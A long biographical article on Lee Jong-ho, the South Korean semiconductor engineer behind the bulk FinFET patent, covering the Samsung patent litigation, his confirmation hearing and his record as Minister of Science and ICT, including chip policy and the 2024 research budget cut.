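# Lee Jong-ho: semiconductor engineer and South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT, 2022–2024

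## Career: from Kyungpook to Seoul National University and the cabinet

Lee Jong-ho (이종호, born 1966) is a South Korean semiconductor engineer and a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University. From 10 May 2022 to 16 August 2024 he was Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) under President Yoon Suk-yeol. Engineers know him for the bulk FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a thin upright wall of silicon joined to an ordinary silicon wafer. He is not the Lee Jong-ho involved in a South Korean stock-manipulation case, and several other chip engineers share his name.

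President Yoon chose Lee as minister in 2022 for his knowledge of semiconductors, but the office also gave him a role in AI governance. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) handles South Korea's AI policy along with research funding and telecoms, so Lee co-hosted the ministers' session when South Korea and the United Kingdom held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

### Training and university posts

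Lee earned a bachelor's degree at Kyungpook National University in Daegu in 1987, then a master's (1989) and a doctorate (1993) at Seoul National University, all in electronic engineering, according to his biography there. As a graduate student, he helped prepare for the opening of the university's shared chip laboratory, the Inter-university Semiconductor Research Center (ISRC). He told lawmakers in 2022 that he had often stayed up all night designing test chips for the centre's fabrication process, as Cha reported in *'Semiconductor Expert' Candidate Lee Jong-ho Explains Patent Disputes, CB, and Myopia Allegations*. He returned to the ISRC as an engineer in 1993 and worked on a process that puts both bipolar and MOS transistors on one chip.

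Lee was on the staff of Wonkwang University in Iksan from 1994 to 2002. For part of that time he also worked at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government laboratory, on very small MOSFETs and ways to isolate neighbouring devices. A MOSFET, the standard transistor in digital chips, uses a voltage on its gate to switch a current between source and drain. His laboratory's page at Seoul National University dates the ETRI work from 1994 to 1998, but his ministry's CV, reproduced in the Austrian education ministry's *Minister of Science and ICT* (BMBWF, 2023), lists the post under 1996.

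From August 1998 to July 1999 Lee was a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he studied double-gate transistors at lengths below 100 nanometres. The second gate helps control a channel too short for one gate to control well. Lee developed the bulk version of the FinFET, a related transistor, in 2001 with KAIST, a research university in Daejeon, according to his official biography in the IAEA's *H.E. Dr Lee Jong-ho*. That date places the invention in his last years at Wonkwang. He moved to Kyungpook as a professor in 2002 and to Seoul National University in September 2009, where the College of Engineering made him vice dean for planning and strategy in 2015.

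Most of his honours date from these years. The IEEE, the international association of electrical engineers, named him a Fellow in 2016 for his work on bulk multiple-gate transistors. It gives that grade to fewer than one in a thousand members each year. The government awarded him a national medal in 2015. Samsung Electronics gave him its Humantech award in 2012. Four years later, the company that managed his patent sued Samsung over the bulk FinFET.

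Published accounts disagree about some of the other dates. His laboratory's page dates the Kyung-Ahm Prize in engineering to 2018, while another biography gives 2017. The laboratory's news list, Seoul National University's *일반 게시판* (2024), places the prize just above a 2017 reunion, which is consistent with 2018 but doesn't prove it. The Scientist of the Month award is dated to either 2006 or 2004, and the National Academy of Engineering of Korea prize to either 2015 or 2007. A career note in Asia Economy's *Samsung, Closed Attitude and Excessive Pride Hinder Innovation* also gives 2015 for the academy's Young Engineer Award, though it may well be based on Lee's own CV.

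The official count in his IAEA biography is 514 published papers on semiconductors and 86 registered patents. How much of the work reached factories is a better measure of his standing, since a patent may never be used. According to his university biography, three of his inventions went into mass production: the bulk FinFET, a saddle-shaped FinFET for the cells of DRAM (a computer's working memory), and a design for the strings of cells in flash storage. That claim comes from Lee's own laboratory, but for the bulk FinFET, at least, there is a court record to check it against.

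### The research centre he directed

Lee became director of the ISRC in 2018, according to the ministry's CV. The Korea Herald's *Renowned chip expert nominated as science minister* has him in the post "since January" 2022, which can't be right because newspapers were calling him the director in May 2021.

The government paid for the centre, which opened on the Seoul National University campus on 12 July 1985. According to Kyung, Park and Song (1997), in *Multi-Project Chip Activities in Korea*, its founders regarded microelectronics as the base technology of modern industry and wanted a shared place where universities could do advanced work on designing and making chips. The centre was also meant to train students, including engineers sent by industry, and to run joint projects between universities and companies. Any university or industrial affiliate could use the equipment. Other accounts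 give 1988 as the start, probably because the centre took some years to get going, as Lee's memory of the preparations also suggests.

Departments share the facilities because few could pay for their own clean room and the machines inside it. Chips have to be made in such a room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. From 1991 the ISRC also offered a multi-project service, in which several designers put their circuits on the same wafer and split the bill. In the mid-1990s, according to Kyung and colleagues, the centre did three runs a year of about ten designs each for universities and small and medium-sized firms, and designers waited about four months for a finished chip. Students still get hands-on time with the process equipment, places on shared wafers and copies of design software, according to Seoul National University's *Global Samsung Semiconductor Special Program*.

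The director of this facility is also a professor, and the job changes hands fairly often. Shin Hyungcheol, another professor of electrical engineering at Seoul National University, held it from 2012 to 2014, followed by the materials scientist Hwang Cheol-Seong from 2014 to 2015. Lee served longer, for about four years. His official biographies list the directorship without any results, so it is hard to say what he changed at the centre.

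The best-documented expansion came in 2023, after he had joined the cabinet, and the Ministry of Education funded it rather than his own ministry. It chose four national universities, including Kyungpook, to build regional centres with 65.7 billion won of support through 2025. According to Asia Economy's *Establishment of Regional Semiconductor Joint Research Centers*, the ISRC was to be the network's hub and teach the other centres how to choose equipment and train staff.

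### The nomination

The directorship brought Lee into contact with the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol. Yoon, who had resigned as prosecutor general in March 2021 and had not yet entered politics, visited the ISRC without aides on 17 May. Lee and a senior colleague, Jeong Deok-gyun, showed him round for about three hours, as Kum reported in *Yoon Seok-yeol Studies 'Semiconductors' This Time*. By the time of Lee's nomination, newspapers were reporting four hours. Yoon put on a clean-room suit, spent more than half an hour among the machines and asked how a wafer differs from a substrate. He remarked that China trained five times as many chip workers as Korea, and asked the professors to let him know what policies they needed.

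Ten months later Yoon won the presidency. Jeong's *Transition Team Receives Separate Reports on Semiconductors* reports that his transition team took a separate briefing on semiconductors a day before the industry ministry's general report, and reviewed a plan to train 100,000 technical staff. On 10 April 2022 Yoon nominated Lee. Kim's profile *Lee Jong-ho, First Minister of Science and ICT Candidate* interpreted the choice as a sign that chips had become a question of survival for the Korean economy. Lee had already been advising the government since 2019 as a member of the ministry's special committee on materials, parts and equipment. At the announcement he said he would work to advance semiconductors, but added that "our country has more than just semiconductors".

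When Lee took over, the issues awaiting him also included a rocket launch, a troubled particle accelerator costing 1.5 trillion won, small nuclear reactors, mid-priced 5G plans, news on web portals, and Google's and Apple's app store commissions, according to Kim, Lim and Kang in *Minister Lee Jong-ho Takes Office at Ministry of Science and ICT*.

Scientists disagreed about whether a chip specialist could manage all this. Kim reported both views in *Minister Nominee Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*. Academic supporters cited Lee's long research record, engineering background and administrative posts. One professor argued that semiconductors were among the few industries that could sustain Korea between the United States and China, and that naming an expert put semiconductors at the centre of science policy.

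The doubts came mostly from government-funded research institutes, where some people reacted with "Another professor?" They thought Lee lacked the reputation and network to cover the whole of science, and seemed to owe the job to his acquaintance with Yoon. They also complained about professors in general. One institute source compared professors' outlook to that of the national training centre for athletes, which picks the best individuals, trains them hard and expects results, without seeing how much depends on steady institutions. The same source feared that the industry ministry, whose incoming minister was also a professor but had administrative experience, would take the lead in industrial policy.

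The critics were anonymous and worked in a sector whose budgets the new minister would influence, so some of their criticism was probably meant to protect their institutions. Their worry about his breadth of experience was still fair, because nothing in Lee's career up to then had required him to settle a telecoms dispute or divide a national research budget among competing fields.

### The confirmation hearing

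South Korea's president chooses the ministers. The National Assembly must hold a hearing on each nominee but has no veto, as NK News noted that spring. If the parties agree, the committee in charge adopts a report on the hearing, and the Speaker forwards it to the president. The president can appoint the nominee without a report, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean President Lee Jae Myung faces mounting criticism over minister picks*. A hearing therefore serves mainly to put a nominee's answers on the public record.

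In his opening statement at his confirmation hearing on 3 May 2022, Lee promised a system led by the private sector and supported by the government, and a decisive lead in semiconductors, AI, space and biotechnology, as Kim reported in *Nominee Lee Jong-ho for Minister of Science and ICT Faces Confirmation Hearing*. In written answers, which Cha summarised, he said Korea was ahead in memory chips but behind in system chips, which include processors. He wanted to apply the know-how from memory chips to system chips and train more people. He also promised a long-term space strategy within the year and support for research on small reactors. He said only that he would consult on and review whether foreign services such as Netflix should pay Korean network operators.

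AI was listed with 6G, cloud computing and the metaverse as a field in which Korea should excel. Neither reporter mentions a question about AI's dangers, which is not very surprising for May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out.

Most of the hard questions concerned money. According to Kim's *Thought It Would Be Clean*, Yang Jeong-suk, an independent lawmaker, said in the morning session that billions of won in public research funds had gone into the bulk FinFET, that co-authors and students had worked on it, and that Lee alone had received some 8 billion won. Lee replied that he had taken care over the legal position at the time, and that American courts and a Korean tribunal had examined the ownership and found no problem. This answered the legal question, but not Yang's question about whether Lee, as minister, would let one person grow rich from publicly funded research because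 the rules had gaps.

Lee had also answered written questions about a related lawsuit. In March 2022 KAIST had sued KIP, the company that managed the patent, in a Wisconsin court, alleging that KIP had embezzled $24 million in royalties. Lee said that he was not a party to the case, only an inventor who received a share of the income from both institutions, and that the government had no need to step in. Staying out was sensible, but he still had a conflict of interest, because he had a financial tie to both sides and would oversee KAIST as minister.

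Lee had put $1 million into convertible bonds (loans that the holder can exchange for shares) of GCT Semiconductor, an American firm that a younger colleague from graduate school had founded. Lee Yong-bin of the Democratic Party, the outgoing president's party, warned that the minister could resign before April 2024, convert the bonds and make a large profit. Lee Jong-ho said that he had permanently given up the right to convert. He had done so on 18 April, eight days after his nomination. This removed the chance of a windfall, but he kept the bonds and so remained a creditor of a company in the industry he was to promote.

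Democratic Party members also pressed him about gift tax on a 2012 property purchase. He and his wife had left it unpaid for almost ten years, and Lee paid 219 million won, including penalties, within days of his nomination. He denied intending to evade tax and said he had followed the instructions of the notary who handled the purchase. Asked why family members had joined him on business trips abroad, he said they had added nothing to the hotel bill and that he would be more careful in future.

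Even so, the committee adopted its report the same day without objection. Lim, in *Science and ICT Committee Adopts Confirmation Report*, records that Democratic Party members had raised the issues of the patent fees, the bonds and the tax, while members of Yoon's People Power Party considered Lee the right person because of his expertise. Lee's term began a week later, on 10 May, and he held his inauguration ceremony in Sejong the next day.

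### Back at the university

Lee left the cabinet in August 2024 and returned to his professorship at Seoul National University. Jang describes his field there as low-power chips for neural networks in *AI Semiconductor & SNU College of Engineering*. His laboratory also works on gas sensors and memory that keeps its data without power.

In an interview with Asia Economy on 17 October, Lee blamed Samsung Electronics' bad year on "a closed attitude and excessive pride". He said Samsung guarded its products so closely that Korean universities could hardly work with it, although competitors had long since taken those products apart. He compared it unfavourably with its Taiwanese rival TSMC, which had sent dozens of engineers to America to help Apple with a defect caused by Apple's own design error. He advised Samsung's senior managers to listen to the people below them and accept that they might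 be mistaken, adding that he had often said "We can be wrong" as minister.

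## The bulk FinFET: how it works, what Lee invented and who owned it

A digital chip depends on transistors that switch off completely. In a flat MOSFET, the source and the drain lie at either end of a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate sits on top of the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of oxide. When the gate is off, an electrical barrier in the channel stops the current. The gate controls this barrier from above, but the drain's voltage also creates a field that reaches sideways into the channel.

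In a long transistor, the drain is too far from the source for its field to matter much. As engineers shorten the gate, the drain's field lowers the barrier and current leaks through, mostly some way below the surface, where the gate has the least control. Engineers call this drain-induced barrier lowering (DIBL). In his patent *Double-gate FinFET device and fabricating method thereof* (US Patent 6,885,055, known in court as the '055 patent), Lee wrote that flat devices with gates under 50 nanometres (nm) were very sensitive to small manufacturing variations, and that those with channels of around 30 nm did not perform well enough for real circuits.

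A second gate helps because it leaves no part of a thin channel far from a gate. Engineers can put one gate above a flat film of silicon and another below it, but the lower one is awkward to build. The FinFET turns the film on its edge, so the channel becomes an upright wall and a single strip of gate material draped over it covers both sides.

Early FinFETs were built on silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers, which have a layer of oxide buried under the surface. The oxide isolates each fin, but it also cuts the fin off from the silicon below. Charge can build up in this "floating body" and shift the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Oxide also conducts heat roughly a hundred times worse than silicon, so the fin runs hot. SOI wafers also cost more than ordinary silicon wafers.

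### The device in the '055 patent

Lee's solution was to leave the fin attached to an ordinary wafer. The patent describes several ways of making the device, but the structure is much the same in each:

1. The manufacturer forms a narrow wall of silicon on the wafer, part of the same crystal. Charge and heat can drain away through its foot.
2. Oxide fills the space around the wall to part of its height. This layer is 20 to 800 nm thick and keeps the gate away from the wafer, because the two would otherwise act as a capacitor and slow the switching.
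3. A much thinner gate oxide covers the exposed sides of the wall. It lets the gate's electric field through but blocks current.
4. Another layer of oxide, at least as thick as the gate oxide, covers the top. If it is much thicker, only the two sides conduct. If it is equally thick, the top can conduct as well.
5. The gate runs across the fin, down both sides and onto the oxide around it. The parts of the fin that stick out from under the gate become the source and drain, and metal contacts connect them to the rest of the chip.

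The attached foot lies below the gate's reach, so current can leak through it from source to drain. Lee addressed this by adjusting the depth of the source and drain. If they stop no more than 50 nm above the surface of the surrounding oxide, the gate covers the whole path and suppresses the leakage. If they go deeper, the transistor carries more current but the gate controls it less well. Lee also suggested widening the fin towards its base and growing extra silicon on the source and drain, both to reduce electrical resistance.

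### The first measurements

In June 2003, Park, Choi and colleagues presented a working device at the VLSI Symposium, a chip technology conference, in Kyoto. In the title of their paper, *Fabrication of body-tied FinFETs (Omega MOSFETs) using bulk Si wafers*, "body-tied" is an early name for the attached fin, and "Omega" refers to the shape of the gate around it. Lee was the last of 17 authors, and the address on the paper was Samsung Electronics' semiconductor research centre.

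The fin was 99 nm high, 30 nm wide at the top and 61 nm wide at the base, under a gate 60 nm long. A wider channel carries more current, and a flat transistor's channel can only be as wide as the strip of wafer it occupies. If the fin's whole height stands clear of the oxide, the channel is about 2 × 99 + 30 = 228 nm wide when both sides and the top conduct, or 198 nm when only the sides do. The slight slope of the sides adds only about 2 nm. In either case, the channel is more than three times as wide as a flat transistor's on the same 61 nm strip, though a real chip also needs gaps between fins.

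Each extra volt on the drain lowered the turn-on voltage by only 24 millivolts, so DIBL was small. The wafer's voltage also had almost no effect on the transistor, which was reassuring because the attached fin might have let the wafer interfere with the channel. Still, a 60 nm gate is a fairly easy test, since flat devices had serious trouble below 50 nm, according to Lee's own patent.

In *A 40 nm body-tied FinFET (OMEGA MOSFET) using bulk Si wafer*, Park, Yoon and Lee (2003) made fins as narrow as 25 nm. Their three-dimensional simulations showed that an ordinary wafer could replace SOI without worsening short-channel problems.

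Lee's two other mass-produced inventions, the saddle FinFET and the flash cell string, are for memory. In the saddle FinFET, the gate sits in a groove cut across the fin and also covers the fin's sides, which lengthens the channel and helps the cell hold its charge.

### Earlier fins, and Lee's co-authors

The fin predates Lee's work. In 1989, engineers at Hitachi described DELTA, a transistor with an upright silicon wall. They began with an ordinary wafer but grew oxide under the wall, which separated it from the silicon below. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the FinFET on SOI wafers in the late 1990s and published a version with a gate shorter than 50 nm in May 2001. Lee's contribution was to keep the fin connected to the wafer and still get the benefit of the double gate.

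Toshiba engineers presented an array of fin transistors on bulk silicon, also meant for DRAM, at the same 2003 symposium. Park and colleagues wrote in their abstract that body-tied FinFETs had been "firstly fabricated", but the conference papers alone aren't enough to establish who was first.

The patent dates are better evidence for Lee. *AMD Partially Invalidates KAIST FinFET Patent in Korean Court* (PatenTrip, 2024) reports that the Korean version of the patent expired in January 2022. Korean patents last 20 years from filing, so it must have been filed in January 2002, about 17 months before the symposium. This fits the official biographies, which date the invention to 2001, when Lee was still at Wonkwang University.

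The same biographies add "in collaboration with KAIST", and The Korea Times (2019) called Lee "one of the key researchers". The US patent, however, lists him as the only inventor. Omitting a real co-inventor can invalidate a patent, so the listing is some evidence that he made the invention alone. Both descriptions are probably right, since Lee worked on a national research project that Wonkwang ran jointly with KAIST but claimed the invention itself as his own.

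The Samsung engineers and Euijoon Yoon of Seoul National University made a real contribution by turning the idea into a device that people could measure, but they did so after Lee had applied for the patent.

### Who owned the patent

KAIST filed the Korean patent in 2002 but did not apply abroad. Lee filed the US application himself in 2003, and the patent issued on 26 April 2005. Kim wrote in the column *A Bottomless Jar* that KAIST and Wonkwang gave up the overseas rights "for unknown reasons". The rights to publicly funded research normally belong to the institution unless it explicitly waives them. Kim reported in *Jo Seung-rae* that Jo, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained a list of 15,548 inventions by KAIST researchers since 2000, and that the bulk FinFET was the only one whose overseas rights had gone to an individual.

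Lee first co-owned the US patent with a company called P&IB. They then assigned it to KAIST IP, which passed it to its American affiliate, KAIST IP US, later renamed KIPB. KAIST IP was a private company, though newspapers often called it the university's licensing arm. KAIST sued it in 2022 over the royalties.

Kyungpook National University reportedly claimed the patent as well. Lee had moved there in 2002, so he was on its staff when he applied in the United States, and universities can often claim their employees' inventions. The counterargument is that he had already made this invention at Wonkwang. Joining a new employer before applying for a patent would not normally give that employer a right to an earlier invention.

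Ownership also came up in Texas, where the court rejected Samsung's challenge to KAIST IP US's standing, its right to sue over the patent. Samsung Electronics' *Notice of Appeal* lists the standing ruling of 6 September 2018 among the decisions the company wanted overturned, but the parties settled before a higher court could decide. Lee was therefore correct to tell lawmakers in 2022 that an American court had looked at the ownership. He also cited a Korean tribunal, but the tribunal cases PatenTrip describes were about whether the Korean patent was valid, not who owned it.

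Intel took a licence in September 2012. It sent people to Korea to negotiate and paid $10 million, according to a patent executive quoted in Kim's *Minister Declares 16 Billion Won in Assets Using Bulkfinpet Technology*. Other reports give the royalty as 10 billion won, a similar sum. For a company of Intel's size, this was a cheap way to avoid a lawsuit. Intel had put its first chips with fin transistors on sale in April 2012, so the licence doesn't show that it got the idea from Lee.

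### The case against Samsung

KAIST IP US was formed in Texas in July 2016, apparently to enforce the patent, according to RPX's *Korea Advanced Institute Sues Global Foundries, Samsung, and Qualcomm*. It sued Samsung, Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries that November. The trial began on 11 June 2018, and four days later the jury found that all three had infringed the patent, but that only Samsung had done so wilfully. It ordered Samsung to pay $400 million. Qualcomm and GlobalFoundries, which relied on Samsung's technology, owed nothing.

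Samsung told the jury that it had worked with the university on the technology and had not infringed the patent, and that the patent was invalid, according to Fortune's *Samsung Told to Pay $400 Million in FinFet Patent Dispute* (2018). KAIST IP said Samsung had dismissed the FinFET as a fad until Intel adopted it.

In *KAIST IP US LLC v. Samsung Electronics Co., LTD., et al* (2020), Judge Rodney Gilstrap of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas reviewed Samsung's technical defences. Samsung argued that its gate was not formed "on" the oxide around the fin because a layer containing hafnium separated them. Gilstrap disagreed, reasoning that a table is still on the floor if there is a rug under it. Samsung also argued that the oxide on top of its fins was not reliably as thick as the oxide on the sides. KAIST IP's expert, Kelin Kuhn, had measured averages of 2.78 nm on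 top and 2.65 nm on the sides, and a Samsung engineer had testified that there was no difference.

The evidence on wilfulness was more damaging. Samsung had known since 2002 that Lee had applied for a patent and wanted Samsung to license it. Lee gave the company presentations in 2006 and 2012, and it was approached again about the patent in 2011 and 2012. Gilstrap wrote that while Samsung was developing the infringing product, it repeatedly told Lee it could not commercialise his invention. The judge was only asking whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, so he did not decide every disputed fact himself.

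Samsung failed at first at the patent office, which turned down four petitions to review the patent, two in October 2017 and two in May 2018. At trial, Samsung argued that an earlier US patent by an inventor named Mizuno already showed a fin on a bulk wafer. Kuhn testified that Mizuno's fin was connected to an SOI wafer, and the jury upheld Lee's patent.

Four months after the verdict, Samsung asked the patent office to re-examine the patent, this time citing a Japanese application by Mizuno that the jury had never seen. The examiners rejected all the claims that KAIST IP had used in the trial. Their decision was not final, and Gilstrap refused to wait for the outcome, calling the request "at least a fourth bite at the apple". His irritation is understandable, but the Mizuno application could still be good evidence even though Samsung cited it late. In Korea, the tribunal upheld the patent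 against Samsung in 2019 and against the chip company AMD in 2023, but in December 2024 the Patent Court overturned part of the AMD decision. It is safer to credit Lee with inventing a form of the bulk FinFET than the bulk FinFET itself.

Gilstrap cut the damages because the jury had awarded a lump sum for the whole life of the patent without the figures to calculate one. KAIST IP's expert had estimated damages of $321,438,451 for about 18 months of sales. Of that, $219,936,743 was for better speed and power efficiency. Gilstrap rejected this part because the expert had not explained why the royalty on a phone should be so much higher than on a separate chip. He doubled the remaining $101,501,708, which was for cheaper manufacturing, to $203,003,416 because the infringement was wilful. He then offered KAIST IP a choice between that sum and a new trial on damages.

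KAIST IP accepted the money, according to Law360's *KAIST IP US LLC v. Samsung Electronics Co., LTD., et al*, and the court entered final judgment on 21 February 2020. By then there was a second lawsuit. KIPB LLC's *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2019) alleged infringement by Samsung's newer 11, 10, 8 and 7 nm processes and the phones that used them, including the Galaxy S8 and S9.

Samsung appealed against the first judgment, but the appeals court dismissed the case on 3 September 2020 at the request of both sides, according to Patexia's *KIPB LLC v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd*. The Texas court closed the second suit a week later with an *Order* that mentions a settlement and a patent licence. No appeals court therefore ruled on the $203 million award, and the award does not show what Samsung actually paid. Burford Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits, reportedly took part of the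 settlement.

### What Lee earned

By October 2022 Lee had made 16.687 billion won from patents, including 16.283 billion from the bulk FinFET, according to Kim's report on Jo's findings. This is about twice the figure Yang Jeong-suk used at the confirmation hearing. Intel's royalty can't account for all of it, even if Lee kept the whole royalty, so much of the rest presumably came from later deals. Apple also settled, in 2019.

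Lee received 64% of the revenue from the US patent, while KAIST's rules gave inventors at most half of what a Korean patent earned. As minister, he had a say in who ran KAIST, because the ministry approves the appointment of its president and board.

Lee declared assets of about 16 billion won at his nomination, the most of anyone in Yoon's first cabinet. Kim reported in the column *Lee Jong-ho Earned 16 Billion Won from 'Public Patents'* that 11.79 billion of this was in bank deposits. Over the previous decade Lee had given about 134 million won to the universities where he had studied or worked, less than 1% of his income from the patent. Kim put most of the blame on the institutions. He argued that Lee had done the work and seen its value, while KAIST and Wonkwang could have recovered the public money many times over if they had filed abroad. That seems fair, although Lee gained more than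 anyone from their mistake.

### After the fin

Chipmakers are now moving away from the fin in their most advanced chips, because a gate that covers two or three sides of the channel is not enough as transistors shrink further. Gate-all-around transistors use thin horizontal sheets of silicon with the gate wrapped round all four sides. Samsung began producing them in 2022 and TSMC in 2025, though factories still make many chips with fins on older processes.

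The next step is to stack whole transistors on top of each other. Samsung researchers presented such a device at the VLSI Symposium in June 2026 (Samsung Semiconductor, *From GAA to 3D Stacked FET*, 2026). The design could double the number of transistors in a given area (권, *삼성전자, 세계 최소 수준 42nm 3D 적층 트랜지스터 구현*, 2026). Its gates repeat every 42 nm, whereas a single gate was 60 nm long in the bulk FinFET that Lee and his co-authors presented at the same conference in 2003.

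## Minister of Science and ICT: chips, research money and AI policy

When Yoon nominated him in April 2022, Lee promised to give the private sector more say in science and digital policy, according to Kim, in *Korea Bets on 'Bandochae'... Yoon Appoints 'Bandochae Expert'*. He also promised to support basic research built on "autonomy and creativity" and to foster new industries such as AI and the metaverse. The first promise came from Yoon, who had campaigned on a joint public-private science committee. Much of Lee's record follows the same pattern, with the president setting the direction, the finance ministry controlling the overall budget, and Lee's ministry working out the details and defending them in public. Lee's own influence is easiest to see in chip policy.

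### Chips and engineers

On 20 June 2022 Lee lectured members of the National Assembly on semiconductors, as he had already lectured Yoon. Lim reported in *Minister Lee Jong-ho* that he repeated his point from the confirmation hearing that South Korea was strong in memory but behind in other chips. A Korea Economic Research Institute study supported this, scoring the country above 90 points in memory technology but only about 50 to 60 in fields such as the design of car chips and software for AI chips.

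Lee wanted the whole government to help address the shortage through training. Yoon had set a target of training 100,000 people. The industry association expected a shortage of only about 30,000 over ten years, though a training target also has to allow for people who retire or go into other work. Lee accepted that Korea needed more engineers but said it was even more important to train outstanding ones, because designing processors takes advanced skills.

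The training schemes that followed did some of both. Under one, My Chip, undergraduates design a chip and a public or private factory makes it. The government planned six production runs in 2024, up from one in 2023. My Chip is much like the shared-wafer service at the ISRC, Lee's old research centre. Other schemes paid for graduate schools in AI chips and gave smaller companies up to 100 million won towards the wages of engineers they found through design contests.

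Government support for AI chips predated Lee's term. President Moon Jae-in's government had published a strategy in October 2020, and Yoon's added a support plan in June 2022 and a scheme to put Korean chips into data centres that December. The largest plan of Lee's term was the AI-Semiconductor Initiative of 25 April 2024, which several ministries wrote together. It aimed to make Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI and the first in low-power AI chips.

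The reasoning, set out in PACST's *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), was that AI was outgrowing its hardware. (PACST is the president's advisory council on science and technology.) Data centres mostly ran AI on graphics processors, which use a lot of electricity and often have to wait for data from memory. Korea led the world in memory and was second in contract chipmaking, so the ministries expected it to do well if the market moved towards chips that use less power. They divided the work into nine tasks:

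1. Artificial general intelligence: AI at least as capable as the median skilled adult.
2. Smaller models: a tenth of the size of the largest ones and half the power use, with at least 98% of the performance.
3. AI safety: models that people can explain and control, and tools to detect deepfakes.
4. Memory chips that do some of the computing themselves, so that less data has to travel to a processor.
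5. Korean AI processors, including neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells.
6. New kinds of transistor and memory cell, and better ways of joining several chips in one package.
7. Data centres that run on Korean AI chips.
8. AI that runs inside phones, cars, robots and other devices.
9. Open software for Korean chips, to reduce the dependence on Nvidia's.

The plan had no overall budget, but it gave costs for three large programmes: 940.5 billion won for the data-centre work, 906 billion for a small factory to test chip materials and equipment, and 556.9 billion for chip packaging. Together they would cost about 2.4 trillion won over seven or eight years, of which the state would pay 1.6 trillion. The first two were still under feasibility review when the ministries published the plan, so their funding was far from certain.

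Some of this looks like Lee's work. He had researched low-power chips for neural networks and memory that keeps its data without power. The sixth task was meant to close the gap between inventing a device and mass-producing it, a gap he knew well from the bulk FinFET. Still, Yoon had announced the initiative at a meeting on 9 April, and no public record shows who wrote which part. Lee also had little time to carry it out, since many of the tasks were to start in 2025 or later and he left office in August 2024. The next government also made chips and AI a priority, and in June 2026 it announced large projects in both, according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (2026).

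On 14 October 2024, two months after leaving office, Lee joined four former industry ministers at a discussion of the chip industry in Seoul. Asia Business Daily reported that the former ministers agreed on the need for direct subsidies, since the United States, Japan and China were all paying them. Lee's quoted remarks were about cooperation. He said that no company could now handle every technology alone, that "a million-strong army does not always win", and that Samsung would recover if it lowered the barriers between itself and universities and research institutes.

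### The cut to the 2024 research budget

In August 2023 Lee announced the first cut to the government's research budget in about thirty years. Reports used two totals, one for all government research and a smaller one for the "major" programmes that Lee's ministry allocates.

| Trillion won | 2023 | Proposed for 2024 | Passed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All government research | 31.1 | 25.9 | 26.5 |
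| Major programmes | 24.9 | 21.5 | 21.9 |

Lawmakers restored about 0.6 trillion won, which left the total research budget 14.7% below the 2023 level. A table in the University of Seoul's *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략* (2025), based on ministry figures, shows a fall of 9.4%. That implies a smaller 2023 budget, about 29.3 trillion won, probably because the government had since stopped counting some spending as research.

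The cut began with Yoon, who told a meeting on public finances on 28 June 2023 that the country should rethink its research spending from zero and complained of a "cartel" protecting its own interests. Soon afterwards he dismissed Lee's first vice minister, who was abroad on official business, and replaced him with a presidential aide. On 10 July Lee told reporters that all this was "a process for conducting proper R&D", according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho*. When they asked whether the state research institutes would all face the same cut, he replied, "Who is saying that?"

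The ministry made its case in a statement of 22 August, reproduced in K-ERC's *The MSIT announces "Innovation Plan for Government R&D system"* (2023). It said Korea already ranked fifth in the world in the amount of research it did, but had hardly changed how it organised that research. It also said that earlier governments had taken the easy route of raising the budget, that some of the money had gone to small companies without proper evaluation, and that some short-term projects had grown very quickly. The ministry would merge or close 108 projects, saving 3.4 trillion won, and restructure the lowest-rated fifth of projects every year.

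It would also spend more in seven fields, including 20.1% more on quantum technology, 5.5% more on semiconductors and 4.5% more on AI. Grants for outstanding young researchers would rise by 45%. Funding would fall by 6.2% for basic research and by 10.8% for the state institutes.

Lee blamed the waste on the Moon government's spending. The finance minister, Choo Kyung-ho, argued similarly in parliament that October that the budget should have separated "the wheat and the chaff" but had grown in many areas at once (Asia Business Daily, *Choo Kyung-ho "R&D Budget Excessively Increased... Adjusting Fragmented Execution"*, 2023).

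South Korea's government research budget grew by 58%, from 19.7 trillion won in 2018 to 31.1 trillion in 2023, according to the government's *2023년 정부연구개발사업 부처합동설명회* (2023). Total government spending rose by 49% over the same years, so most of the growth in research funding came from the growth of the state budget as a whole. Research took 4.6% of government spending in 2018 and 4.9% in 2023, the same share as in 2013. The increase isn't in itself evidence of waste. To show waste, the ministry needed to explain what was wrong with the projects it was cutting.

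In an Asia Business Daily column, *The 'Shock and Haste' of Government R&D Budget Cuts*, a reporter accepted that some money had been spread around regardless of need, but complained that nobody had explained where the cartel was or how it had wasted money. A coalition of researchers demanded a full list of the cut projects with the reasons for each, according to Asia Business Daily's *Internal Crackdown and Division Encouraged Within Research Institutes*. It also called on Lee to take responsibility.

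Critics also objected to the effects on science. The Korea Times reported that two state institutes, one for chemistry and one for scientific information, faced cuts of 28%, and that the institute behind Korea's space rocket faced a 23% cut. One employee of the chemistry institute wrote on an anonymous app that they had decided on a job in Europe because of the cut, Park (2023) reported in *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget*. Park also reported fears that closing the lowest-rated projects would punish failure when other countries were learning to tolerate it. Hartmut Michel, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected to judging researchers by how many papers they published in top journals, The Korea Times wrote.

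The promise to protect AI was also open to question. Figures the state institutes gave a lawmaker showed their AI research money falling 28%, from 95.2 billion won to 68.4 billion, according to The Korea Times. This cut and the ministry's 4.5% increase could both be true, since the institutes are only one of the places that do AI research. But the people working in them must have found it hard to see AI as a priority.

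Opposition lawmakers thought the real reason was a shortage of tax revenue. In the October hearings, Min Hyung-bae of the Democratic Party said that one word from the president had thrown science into a mess and that national projects were suffering. Lee answered that the projects could go ahead "without any setbacks", according to Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Dispute… Ruling Party "Accumulated Inefficiency"* (2023). Members of Yoon's party replied that the money belonged to taxpayers and that years of increases had not won Korea a Nobel Prize in science.

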